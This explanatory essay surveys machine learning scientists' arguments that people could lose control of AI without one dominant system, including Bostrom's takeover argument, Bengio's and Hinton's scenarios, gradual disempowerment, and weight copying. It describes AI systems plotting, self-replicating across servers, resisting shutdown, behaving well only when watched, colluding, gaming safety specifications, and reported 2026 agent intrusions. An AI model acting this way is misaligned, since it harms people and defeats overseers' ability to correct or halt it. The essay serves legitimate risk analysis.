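# Losing control of AI without a decisive strategic advantage: the arguments of machine learning scientists

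## What is loss of control, and what is a decisive strategic advantage?

Loss of control is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to three pioneers of computing, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, between 1950 and 1966. Its best-known modern form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares humanity's possible future to the present position of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on themselves. In the scenario that made the book famous, one machine gets so far ahead of everybody else that nobody can stop it. Several leading machine learning scientists argue that people could lose control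 without any machine getting that far ahead.

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. A training process adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs score well; developers don't write them by hand. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Each running instance is called a copy. The hardware limits how many copies can run, and they all start with the same abilities and faults. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps with little human direction, for example by editing files, using websites or handing tasks to other agents.

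A system is misaligned when its behaviour, with or without malice, conflicts with what its developers, its users or society intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a game-playing system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin. The coin lay in one spot during training, and the system learned to go to that spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. Human feedback can go wrong in a similar way. The report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which human ratings made AI systems better at convincing the raters but no better at giving correct answers.

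### Bostrom's two terms

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The risk analysts Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, quote Bostrom's phrase for what the holder can achieve, "complete world domination". The size of the lead required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. A machine that destroyed civilisation and itself in the process would never have held a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it would not have dominated the world.

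The holder of such an advantage could use it to set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The definition is broad enough to include both a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that works almost unnoticed in the background.

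A singleton can also form without conquest. Bostrom imagines one that grows out of a moral code whose followers favor one another, which gives others a self-interested reason to join until everyone has. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore one of several ways a singleton could form, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that some singleton will eventually form.

In a world of many states, a country that ruins its economy falls behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run societies may inspire reform. None of this can happen to a singleton that covers the whole world, because there are no outsiders. Bostrom writes that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be "perpetually stable".

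### The classical argument in steps

Barrett and Baum break the takeover scenario into five steps. Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, breaks it into a longer series of propositions. Reduced to what matters here, it runs:

1. People build an AI system that can improve its own software or hardware. Each improved version is better at making the next improvement, and the system soon far exceeds human intelligence.
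2. This happens so fast that no rival catches up. One system gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The system's goals conflict with what people want.
4. The system uses its advantage to take over, and nobody can take control back.

Behind the claim of rapid self-improvement is a short equation, which Benthall reproduces:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence. *O* is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose outside researchers contribute a fixed effort β, and the system adds effort of its own in proportion to its intelligence, so that *O* = α*I* + β. Suppose also that *R* stays constant at some value *k*. Then

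$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}$$

and intelligence grows exponentially, because every gain speeds up the next one. This is the "intelligence explosion".

Exponential growth doesn't by itself put one system far ahead, however, since rivals may be growing exponentially too. The size of the lead depends on how fast they grow. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports the estimate that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If two projects are on the same growth curve six months apart, and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the factor is 64, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million. The same six-month lead can therefore be trivial or overwhelming, which is why so much of the debate about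 Bostrom's argument has been about the speed of takeoff.

Benthall disputes the explosion itself. Recalcitrance may rise as a system uses up the easy improvements and has to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as optimization power does, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion. Benthall also argues that a machine cannot improve its predictions indefinitely just by rewriting itself, because its calculations can at best be exact, its speed depends on its hardware, and better data has to come from the world. These limits constrain a system working in isolation much more than one that can obtain more computers and data. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive.

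Another objection disputes the lead rather than the growth rate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, writes in a guest contribution to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread. A small group that invents something normally earns more by selling or leasing it than by hoarding it, and if it hoards it, bigger groups overtake it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Grace adds that AI could become more capable than all of humanity together without any AI system holding a decisive strategic advantage, for example if its many instances worked for different owners and so never acted as one party.

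The case for conflicting goals rests on two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system doesn't become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bengio's 2025 report repeats one researcher's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

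Some mathematical models support this reasoning, but Bengio points out that key ones assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to learn any of the possible lessons from its training, which is false. However strong this part of the argument is, it doesn't depend on a system having a lead over its rivals, so it applies to many average systems as much as to a single dominant one.

The steps form a chain. Barrett and Baum draw their version as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to analyse accidents at nuclear power plants, with six conditions that must all hold before catastrophe follows. Anyone who rejects the second step, in which a single system gets far ahead, must therefore reject the whole classical argument, though they may still have other reasons for concern about AI. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026)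 places Barrett and Baum among several authors who object to reading the case for catastrophic risk as one such chain and instead map many separate paths.

The machine learning scientists who drop the second step describe four paths. Many copies of AI systems, none of them dominant, could together become able to overpower people, a position known as a collective advantage. AI systems could gain influence by persuading people to act on their behalf or to leave them alone. Firms and governments could depend on AI so heavily that they would not accept the losses from withdrawing it. And people could grant AI systems autonomy in small steps, each reasonable at the time, until no one can oversee the result.

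Bostrom was already writing about a slow route in 2002. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people might lose influence bit by bit, quotes his article from that year on a future in which evolutionary development wears away humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom noted that this might take a long time and that near-term choices could still determine whether it happens.

Kasirzadeh has since turned the contrast into two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of institutions build up until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. The accumulative hypothesis still ends in a collapse, whereas along the four routes people could lose control while the economy ran smoothly, without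 any visible breakdown.

### How the official definitions treat regaining control

The closest thing to an official definition of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Control means being able to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the first half of the definition but requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

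Under the 2025 wording, losing control meant that nobody could see a way to regain it. A society that knew it could regain control by switching certain systems off, but couldn't bear to do so, arguably would not have lost control. Under the 2026 wording it would have, if the cost of switching them off were high enough. The newer wording therefore includes the economic routes to loss of control, in which people know how to switch the systems off.

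Other definitions don't mention recovery. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies methods from industrial accident analysis to AI, quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, whose definition concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A failure that engineers fixed within days would fit that definition, but not the one in either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. This is one reason why arguments about whether loss of control has "already happened" tend not to be settled.

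None of these definitions implies that loss of control is catastrophic. Barrett and Baum explicitly assume that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not inherently catastrophic, though they grant that others will contest this. According to Bengio's 2025 report, the consequences of loss of control could be mild, but some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, and others find loss of control implausible.

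### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition divides loss of control into two kinds. In the active kind, AI systems themselves work to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They might do so because somebody instructed them to, or because they are misaligned. According to the 2025 edition, this can happen only if the systems have the necessary capabilities and use them. The 2026 edition adds a third condition, that their deployment gives them the opportunity. How much damage a system could do depends on how critical the processes it touches are and on what access and permissions it has. People decide all of that, so even active loss of control depends partly on what they have already handed over.

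In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that don't resist oversight but work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check them meaningfully. People may also be able to check but stop doing so, because they trust the system and no rule requires them to look. Bengio links this to research on automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely complacently on automated recommendations. Competition makes it worse, since a company or government may delegate more than it would like in order to keep up with a rival that already has.

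Bengio remarks that passive scenarios have "received particularly limited study", and most of the 2025 section covers active loss of control. A footnote in the 2026 section excludes passive loss of control, although the chapter on human autonomy covers some similar ground. The best official surveys of the evidence therefore offer the least on economic dependence and step-by-step autonomy, through which people can lose control without any machine resisting them.

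Active and passive loss of control differ in who undermines control, while Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ in how the harm arrives. People sometimes confuse the two distinctions, but a loss of control could be both active and accumulative, for example if AI systems weakened oversight a little at a time for years.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

When people call a loss of control irreversible, they can mean three quite different things.

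They can mean that undoing it is physically impossible, so no amount of spending or cooperation would restore control. A hostile singleton would make losing control irreversible in this sense, because a singleton by definition can defeat every challenge.

People who call a loss of control irreversible can mean that it could be undone, but only by causing more harm than anyone will accept. For example, a country's power grid, hospitals and payment systems might all run on AI agents, years after their human operators retired. The government could switch the agents off tomorrow, but it doesn't because months of blackouts and unpaid wages would follow. This kind of irreversibility lasts only as long as switching the agents off would be so harmful, so the country could make the loss of control reversible by training new operators.

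Or they can mean that people could undo it without giving up much, but fail to because they cannot coordinate. For example, ten banks might each have handed their trading to AI systems nobody can audit. If all ten went back to human traders, each would lose a little profit and all would be safer. If one went back alone, the other nine would take its customers, so none does, even though every bank would vote for all ten to go back together.

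A single authority over everyone involved would order the banks to withdraw at once but would leave the power grid alone. The 2026 definition explicitly covers cases where regaining control is physically impossible or too damaging to accept. It fits the bank example less well, because regaining control would ruin any bank that tried it alone but would cost the banks little if they acted together.

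Bengio offers computer viruses as an analogy, and they are a mild real-world case. They have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The owner of an infected machine can usually clean it, but nobody can get every owner to do so at the same time.

Bostrom writes that every possible singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. If no system or government ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, the most obvious way to reach physical irreversibility is ruled out. But unless a singleton forms in some other way, there is also no one who can order all the banks to withdraw on the same day.

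## Which machine learning scientists argue that control could be lost without one dominant system?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that control could be lost without Bostrom's single machine. The short paper, which its twenty-five co-authors call a consensus paper, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Their co-authors include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how extreme risks from AI would arise, and they describe two different routes to loss of control.

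### A plot, or no plot

In one scenario, AI systems end up with undesirable goals. Someone may have planted the goals on purpose, the reward signal may have missed part of what the developers meant, or the training data may have left out a situation that the systems later meet. The systems then gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, and form coalitions with people and other AI systems. They copy themselves across servers as computer worms do, and plant security holes in the software behind banks, supply chains and armed forces. The paper refers to AI systems in the plural throughout, and a system already more powerful than everyone else would have little need for coalitions.

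The other route is through competition. AI systems, the authors write, "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". Once AI works faster and more cheaply than people, a company, government or army that still pays people to check its decisions may lose out to competitors that don't. So they all cut back on these checks, and AI systems take on critical roles whatever their goals are.

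Bengio and colleagues then warn that people may "irreversibly lose control" by either route. They explain why the loss would be irreversible only for the route where AI systems plot, since copies scattered across the world's servers are hard to find and delete. A company that has stopped checking its AI systems could start again at any time, but competition deters it, as it deterred the ten banks that would all have preferred human traders. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of AI systems in key roles, which is a sensible answer to this competitive pressure as long as governments can still do it.

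The gap in power between the most capable AI system and its rivals is different from the gap between AI systems taken together and people. A holder of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is ahead of both its rivals and people. The arguments in the *Science* paper don't depend on one AI system being ahead of the others. The plot requires AI systems to be much better than people at things like hacking and manipulation, while the handover requires only that AI be cheap and good enough for firms to prefer it.

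### When no AI system seeks control

Popular accounts tend to leave out the handover of control to AI. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes two kinds of doomsday scenario, one in which a self-improving superintelligence controls people and another in which rogue states or criminals use AI. Several researchers have described the handover in more detail than the *Science* paper does.

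Towards the end of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book mostly about machines that pursue a badly chosen objective too well, Russell turns to enfeeblement, the loss of ability in people who let machines do everything for them. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning what keeps civilisation going, because knowledge was of no use unless somebody had it in their head. Machines that can run things by themselves remove that practical reason to learn, and Russell thinks this loss of ability would be very hard to reverse.

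The machines in this scenario can be perfectly obedient. Russell expects well-designed ones to discourage people from relying on them too much, but worries that people will be too short-sighted to listen. This is the gentlest of the scenarios, and the case for its being permanent is the weakest, because a later generation that wanted its skills back could presumably learn them from the same machines. Russell calls the remedy cultural rather than technical.

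Christiano gives a stronger reason why people might not regain control. In his blog post *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he writes that failure will probably differ from the usual picture, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. One of his two alternatives starts from the fact that machine learning is best at improving whatever people can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an AI system used to lower the reported figures may find ways to stop people reporting. While AI is weak, people notice such problems and fix the measure. As it improves, they understand less of how it raises the score, and their own reasoning can no longer compete with the manipulation it has learned. Profits rise and people feel safe and well informed, so there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country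 that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano's argument assumes AI systems that do something other than what people want. Krueger and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, assume less. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they and four co-authors argue that people could lose their influence through incremental improvements in AI, because economies, cultures and states that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or conspiring with another. They call the resulting loss "effectively irreversible", because the institutions people might use to reverse it would by then have stopped responding to them.

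Competition also affects which AI systems exist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over people, and Bengio took up the idea the same year in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems, and others copy the versions that perform best. Systems that act more autonomously can learn faster, so selection favours autonomy even if nobody intends it to. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside therefore treat the race between companies and between armies as a source of catastrophe separate from rogue AI. Bengio connects the two, because he fears that selection will eventually produce a system that values its own survival above everything else.

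### When several AI systems seek power

Christiano's other alternative does involve AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well as long as people are watching. Such systems could spread through the economy while doing useful work. A shock, such as a war, a large cyberattack or a natural disaster, could then make a few automated systems fail. The disturbance pushes others into situations that their training never covered, and they fail as well. By then people can't manage without them. The systems don't need a common plan, because the same shock sets off all the failures. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is similar.

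Christiano has continued to warn about misaligned AI. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Hinton both spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and described the time left to make AI safe as shrinking fast.

Hinton argues, among other things, that copies of an AI system can pool what they learn and that a clever system could talk people out of switching it off. Neither argument depends on a single leader. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, he said that if several superintelligent systems competed for computing power, the one that got the most would become the smartest, and any system with a slightly stronger drive to preserve itself would tend to win. Hinton therefore sees rivalry between AI systems as one of the things that make AI dangerous, whereas in Bostrom's argument it would save people from a takeover.

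Hinton doesn't think anyone has to give an AI system a hostile goal for it to turn against people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his view that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", which is a plainer version of the instrumental convergence thesis. Hinton adds that present systems put achieving whatever goal people give them ahead of people's well-being.

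Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that most safety research has been about a single rogue superintelligence, and ask for more work on groups of AI systems. They argue that if two systems can each reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to. Instances of the same system are especially likely to cooperate, since they probably share their goals. Even narrow systems, each harmless alone, could combine complementary skills. They suggest that AI systems may find it easier than people to cooperate, because they communicate quickly and might be able to inspect one another's workings. This last point is conjecture, which they present as something to study.

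They also doubt that friendly AI systems would offer much protection, because attack may be easier than defence. A rogue system could prepare a virus in secret and release it. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production would still take months or years. In this argument, the advantage comes from striking first rather than from the lead over rivals that Bostrom describes. This is a good reason to fear that a system no better than its rivals could do great damage, but a weaker reason to expect it to end up in charge, since it would still have to deal with those rivals afterwards.

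Bengio and Hinton both compare AI to other forms of life. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, Bengio fears that AI systems able to improve themselves would in effect be a new and more intelligent species. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) both report that Hinton has spoken of "alien beings". In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare AI to invasive species, which can push native ones into a diminished role or out of existence. This comparison suits an argument without a dominant system, because a species such as the grey squirrel in Britain can do this without any one animal dominating. But invasive animals breed by themselves, whereas companies decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire. The comparison works only once people have lost that control, or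 once competitive pressure leaves them little choice.

### What remains of the classical argument

A reader of the *Science* paper might conclude that its lead author had given up on the runaway machine. He hadn't. The year before, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, had asked readers to put numbers on four statements, all on the assumption that no relevant regulation arrives:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
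- *B*: given *A*, someone will instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: even then, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr)\times(1-P_D)$$

For example, a reader who chose 50, 10, 30 and 70 percent would get a risk of between 5 and 6 percent. The formula has no term for one system pulling ahead. Statement *A* describes the opposite, a world in which a great many companies could build such a system.

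But in answer to a later question, Bengio writes that the scenario he is "most concerned with" is a sudden jump, in which someone finds an improved algorithm, scales it up with existing data and computers, and gets a system far more intelligent than people or than every other AI. Whoever runs it has something like dynamite in their hands. Bengio worries about this because many safe AI systems of comparable intelligence could help people counter a rogue one, and after a jump there would be no comparable systems. He adds that if intelligence grows slowly enough, people and their institutions have a chance to adapt.

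That last remark is hard to reconcile with Krueger and Duvenaud's view that people lose their influence through slow progress. This is perhaps the most important disagreement among the researchers who worry about loss of control. Slow progress gives engineers time to catch a rogue system, but it also gives firms time to dismiss the people who could do the work without AI. Which effect matters more depends on whether institutions use the time well, and Bengio assumes that at least some of them will.

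Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, published a year after the FAQ, explains how the jump could happen. Once one trained system matches the best human AI researchers, a single company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and AI might go from human-level to far beyond within months. He also writes that deals last only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and he doubts that such a balance would hold between people and a superintelligence. Because the balance is between humanity and AI, it could fail even if several AI systems were equally strong.

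Also in 2024, Bengio used Bostrom's own term in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper for the Aspen Institute. He warns that malicious use of AI could gradually allow extreme concentrations of power, in the hands of the companies, countries or individuals directing a superintelligent AI, unless some opposing power prevents any such AI from "acquiring a decisive strategic advantage". He does not use the term for rogue AI, but he still describes a takeover, in which rogue systems "could gradually control more of their environment", first to protect themselves and then to make sure that people can never turn them off.

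Bengio's later writing emphasizes the jump less. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that there may be no definite moment when AI reaches human level, because it is already superhuman at some things and poor at others, and that the risk may instead rise steadily as skills such as hacking improve. They still take seriously the possibility that something far more powerful could follow human-level AI after only a short interval. In December of that year, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) listed concentration of power and loss of control to rogue AI as separate categories of catastrophe, alongside chaos caused by weak actors.

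By 2026 Bengio was writing about incidents that had already happened. In February he told the newsletter Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. In a Korea Times interview, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he worried about agents that could enter any company, and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. None of this requires a dominant system, but all of it concerns AI systems that act against people's wishes. He gives much less attention to the handover described in the text he co-signed in 2024.

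Hinton also keeps the first step of Bostrom's classical argument, self-improvement, without concluding that one system ends up alone in front. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an October interview, he thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare if models keep improving quickly and AI begins to help build its successors. He wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must.

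Hendrycks has moved closer to Bostrom. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes people gradually losing control as they come to depend on AI. But their main fear is that one state will automate AI research, pull far ahead and gain a monopoly on power, or lose control of the project in the attempt. They expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt, and hope that the threat alone will deter it. The proposal makes sense only if a decisive advantage is a real possibility.

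### The answers side by side

In the table, "no" means that the scenario works without the condition, even if its author also thinks the condition might hold.

| Scenario | One dominant system? | Sudden jump in ability? | AI systems that seek power? | What people could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues in *Science* (2024), plot | No | No | Yes | The spread of copies, and their hold on critical computer systems |
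| The same paper, handover | No | No | No | Delegation that competition enforces |
| Bengio's FAQ (2023) | No, but he fears this case most | No, but he fears this case most | Yes, unless a person supplies the catastrophic goal | The release of a system that people can't unplug |
| Bengio and colleagues (2025) | No | No | Yes, at least self-preservation | A takeover by systems that no longer need people |
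| Hinton (2023–2026) | No | No, though he expects AI to speed up its own development | Yes, as a subgoal | The loss of the ability to switch AI off |
| Russell (2019), enfeeblement | No | No | No | A break in teaching between generations (very hard to undo) |
| Christiano (2019), measurable goals | No | No | No | The loss of people's grip on how society works |
| Christiano (2019), influence-seeking | No | No | Yes | A chain of failures in systems that people can't replace |
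| Hendrycks and co-authors (2023), race | No | No | No | Dependence on AI systems |
| Hendrycks and co-authors (2025), main scenario | Yes, one state's project | Yes | No | One state's monopoly, or the escape of its AI |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | No | No | No | The loss of influence over institutions that no longer need people |

When AI systems seek power, the author can point to the systems themselves as what would resist efforts to regain control, but otherwise the obstacle is always other people, whether competitors, foreign states or unresponsive institutions.

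### LeCun's rejection of the whole worry

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. He thinks both are wrong. Bengio calls him a friend and has debated him many times.

LeCun's oldest argument is that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this drive evolved in social animals, so nobody has to build it into a machine. He has also argued that engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines, and that well-funded groups will build AI systems to stop any that go wrong. He also thinks the danger is remote. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was nonsense and that current systems were less intelligent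 than a cat because they lacked lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan.

The comparison with a cat is much less convincing now. In July 2026, ABC News reports, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. The argument about motives has held up better, but it answers only part of the case. Bengio agrees that nobody should give AI a survival instinct, but argues that instrumental convergence could lead a system to preserve itself without one, and that some people might install one deliberately. He also agrees that AI systems built purely as tools would be safe, but says that nobody yet knows how to build them reliably.

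Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, arguing that a baby is the rare case of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. In August 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. He argued that engineers should build AI systems that can only pursue objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails, the most important being submission to humans and empathy.

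Much therefore depends on whether guardrails hold, and Bengio gives a reason to doubt that they will. Suppose that developers give a system a goal *G* and a safety specification *S*, written in ordinary language and so never complete. No problem arises if the system can easily reach *G* without breaking *S* on any reading. Otherwise it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a capable system will find readings of *S* that keep to its letter but defeat its purpose, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. The incidents of July 2026 don't settle whether guardrails hold, because people had switched off some of them in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but they do show that an AI system can break into other people's computers without any wish to dominate them.

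Even guardrails that worked perfectly would not stop people from handing control to AI. In Russell's account, people become enfeebled while their machines obey them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the loss of control comes from firms and states that find AI more useful than people, and a submissive and empathetic AI system would be even more useful to them. To answer this part of the case, LeCun would have to argue that AI will remain too limited to replace people on that scale, or that people will refuse to let it.

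## What difference does it make that AI systems can be copied?

Once a firm has trained an AI system to do accounts, it can run as many copies as its computers allow and put them all to work the same afternoon, whereas training a person gives it only one accountant. Both routes in the *Science* paper depend on this. The plot needs copies on servers around the world, and firms can hand over work on a large scale only to systems that exist in large numbers. Hinton thinks copying also matters because it lets machines learn from one another in a way that people can't.

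### Pooling what each copy learns

Hinton came to the argument through a failed project. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalls spending his last couple of years at Google trying to run language models on analogue hardware, which might need 30 watts, like a brain, instead of a megawatt. Each piece of analogue hardware behaves slightly differently, and a network learns to use the quirks of the piece it is trained on, so its weights are useless on any other. The project made him appreciate that digital computers, though they use far more electricity, can run the same weights on different machines.

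On digital computers, the same weights give the same results on any machine. Developers can therefore load one model onto thousands of machines and train all the copies together:

1. Every copy starts with identical weights.
2. Each copy processes different data and calculates, for every weight, a small change that would have improved its output.
3. The machines exchange these lists of changes and average them.
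4. Every copy applies the average, so all the copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

Suppose that one of the weights is 0.50. Copy A's data suggests raising it by 0.04, and copy B's data suggests lowering it by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51, and each now reflects data that only the other one processed. For all the weights together, with *N* copies,

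$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

where *w* is the list of weights and Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of changes from copy *i*. In the simplest form of training, this is exactly the change that a single copy would have made after processing all the data by itself. The difference is that a thousand copies get through the data about a thousand times faster.

People can't copy connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired alike and one brain's strengths would be useless in another. A teacher produces sentences, and the students adjust their own connections until they would have said something similar. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

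Hinton put numbers on the difference in a July 2025 interview, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes. A sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits each time they average. Even at one bit per weight, the ratio is

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits per round}}{10^{2}\ \text{bits per sentence}} = 10^{10}\ \text{sentences per round}$$

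Someone speaking ten sentences a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to say ten billion sentences. Bengio makes the same argument in his FAQ and estimates that human language conveys only a few bits per second. At that rate, it would take even longer.

This ratio compares the capacity of two channels, and it exaggerates how much useful information the larger one carries. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) shrank the lists that machines exchange in training by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the models less accurate. Dividing ten billion by 600 still leaves about 17 million. Hinton's summary, in the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, is the more modest "millions of times more efficient". A listener who already knows the subject can also learn far more from a sentence than its 100 bits suggest,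 as when one plumber tells another which valve is leaking. Hinton's conclusion still holds, since even a ratio of a thousand would be a large advantage.

### Copies that are already at work

The averaging works because the copies start from the same weights, learn a little, and average again before their weights diverge too far. Those conditions hold during training, but developers normally freeze a model's weights once they release it, so a copy that helps one customer with a tax form learns nothing that another copy could use. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton told a 2023 conference that whenever one model learns something, "all the others know it". His claim is true of copies in training but mostly false of released copies.

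Hinton gives part of the explanation in the Sana interview. AI models don't make quick, temporary changes to their connections, as brains do, because the hardware is efficient only when it applies the same weights to many inputs at once. If each conversation altered the weights, it would have to be computed separately. Letting each copy learn would therefore lose the savings that make it cheap to run thousands of them.

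Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), considers the lack of continual learning a basic gap in AI. He told a conference in September 2025 that AI needed this ability, "which we don't yet have", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025). He is optimistic about getting it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it knew before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

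Copies of an AI system can share what they find as they work. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, working at the same time, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. The agents shared findings by sending one another 2.7 million messages, not by averaging their weights. From time to time, staff also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and add them to the other groups' prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, OpenAI moved the agents over to it.

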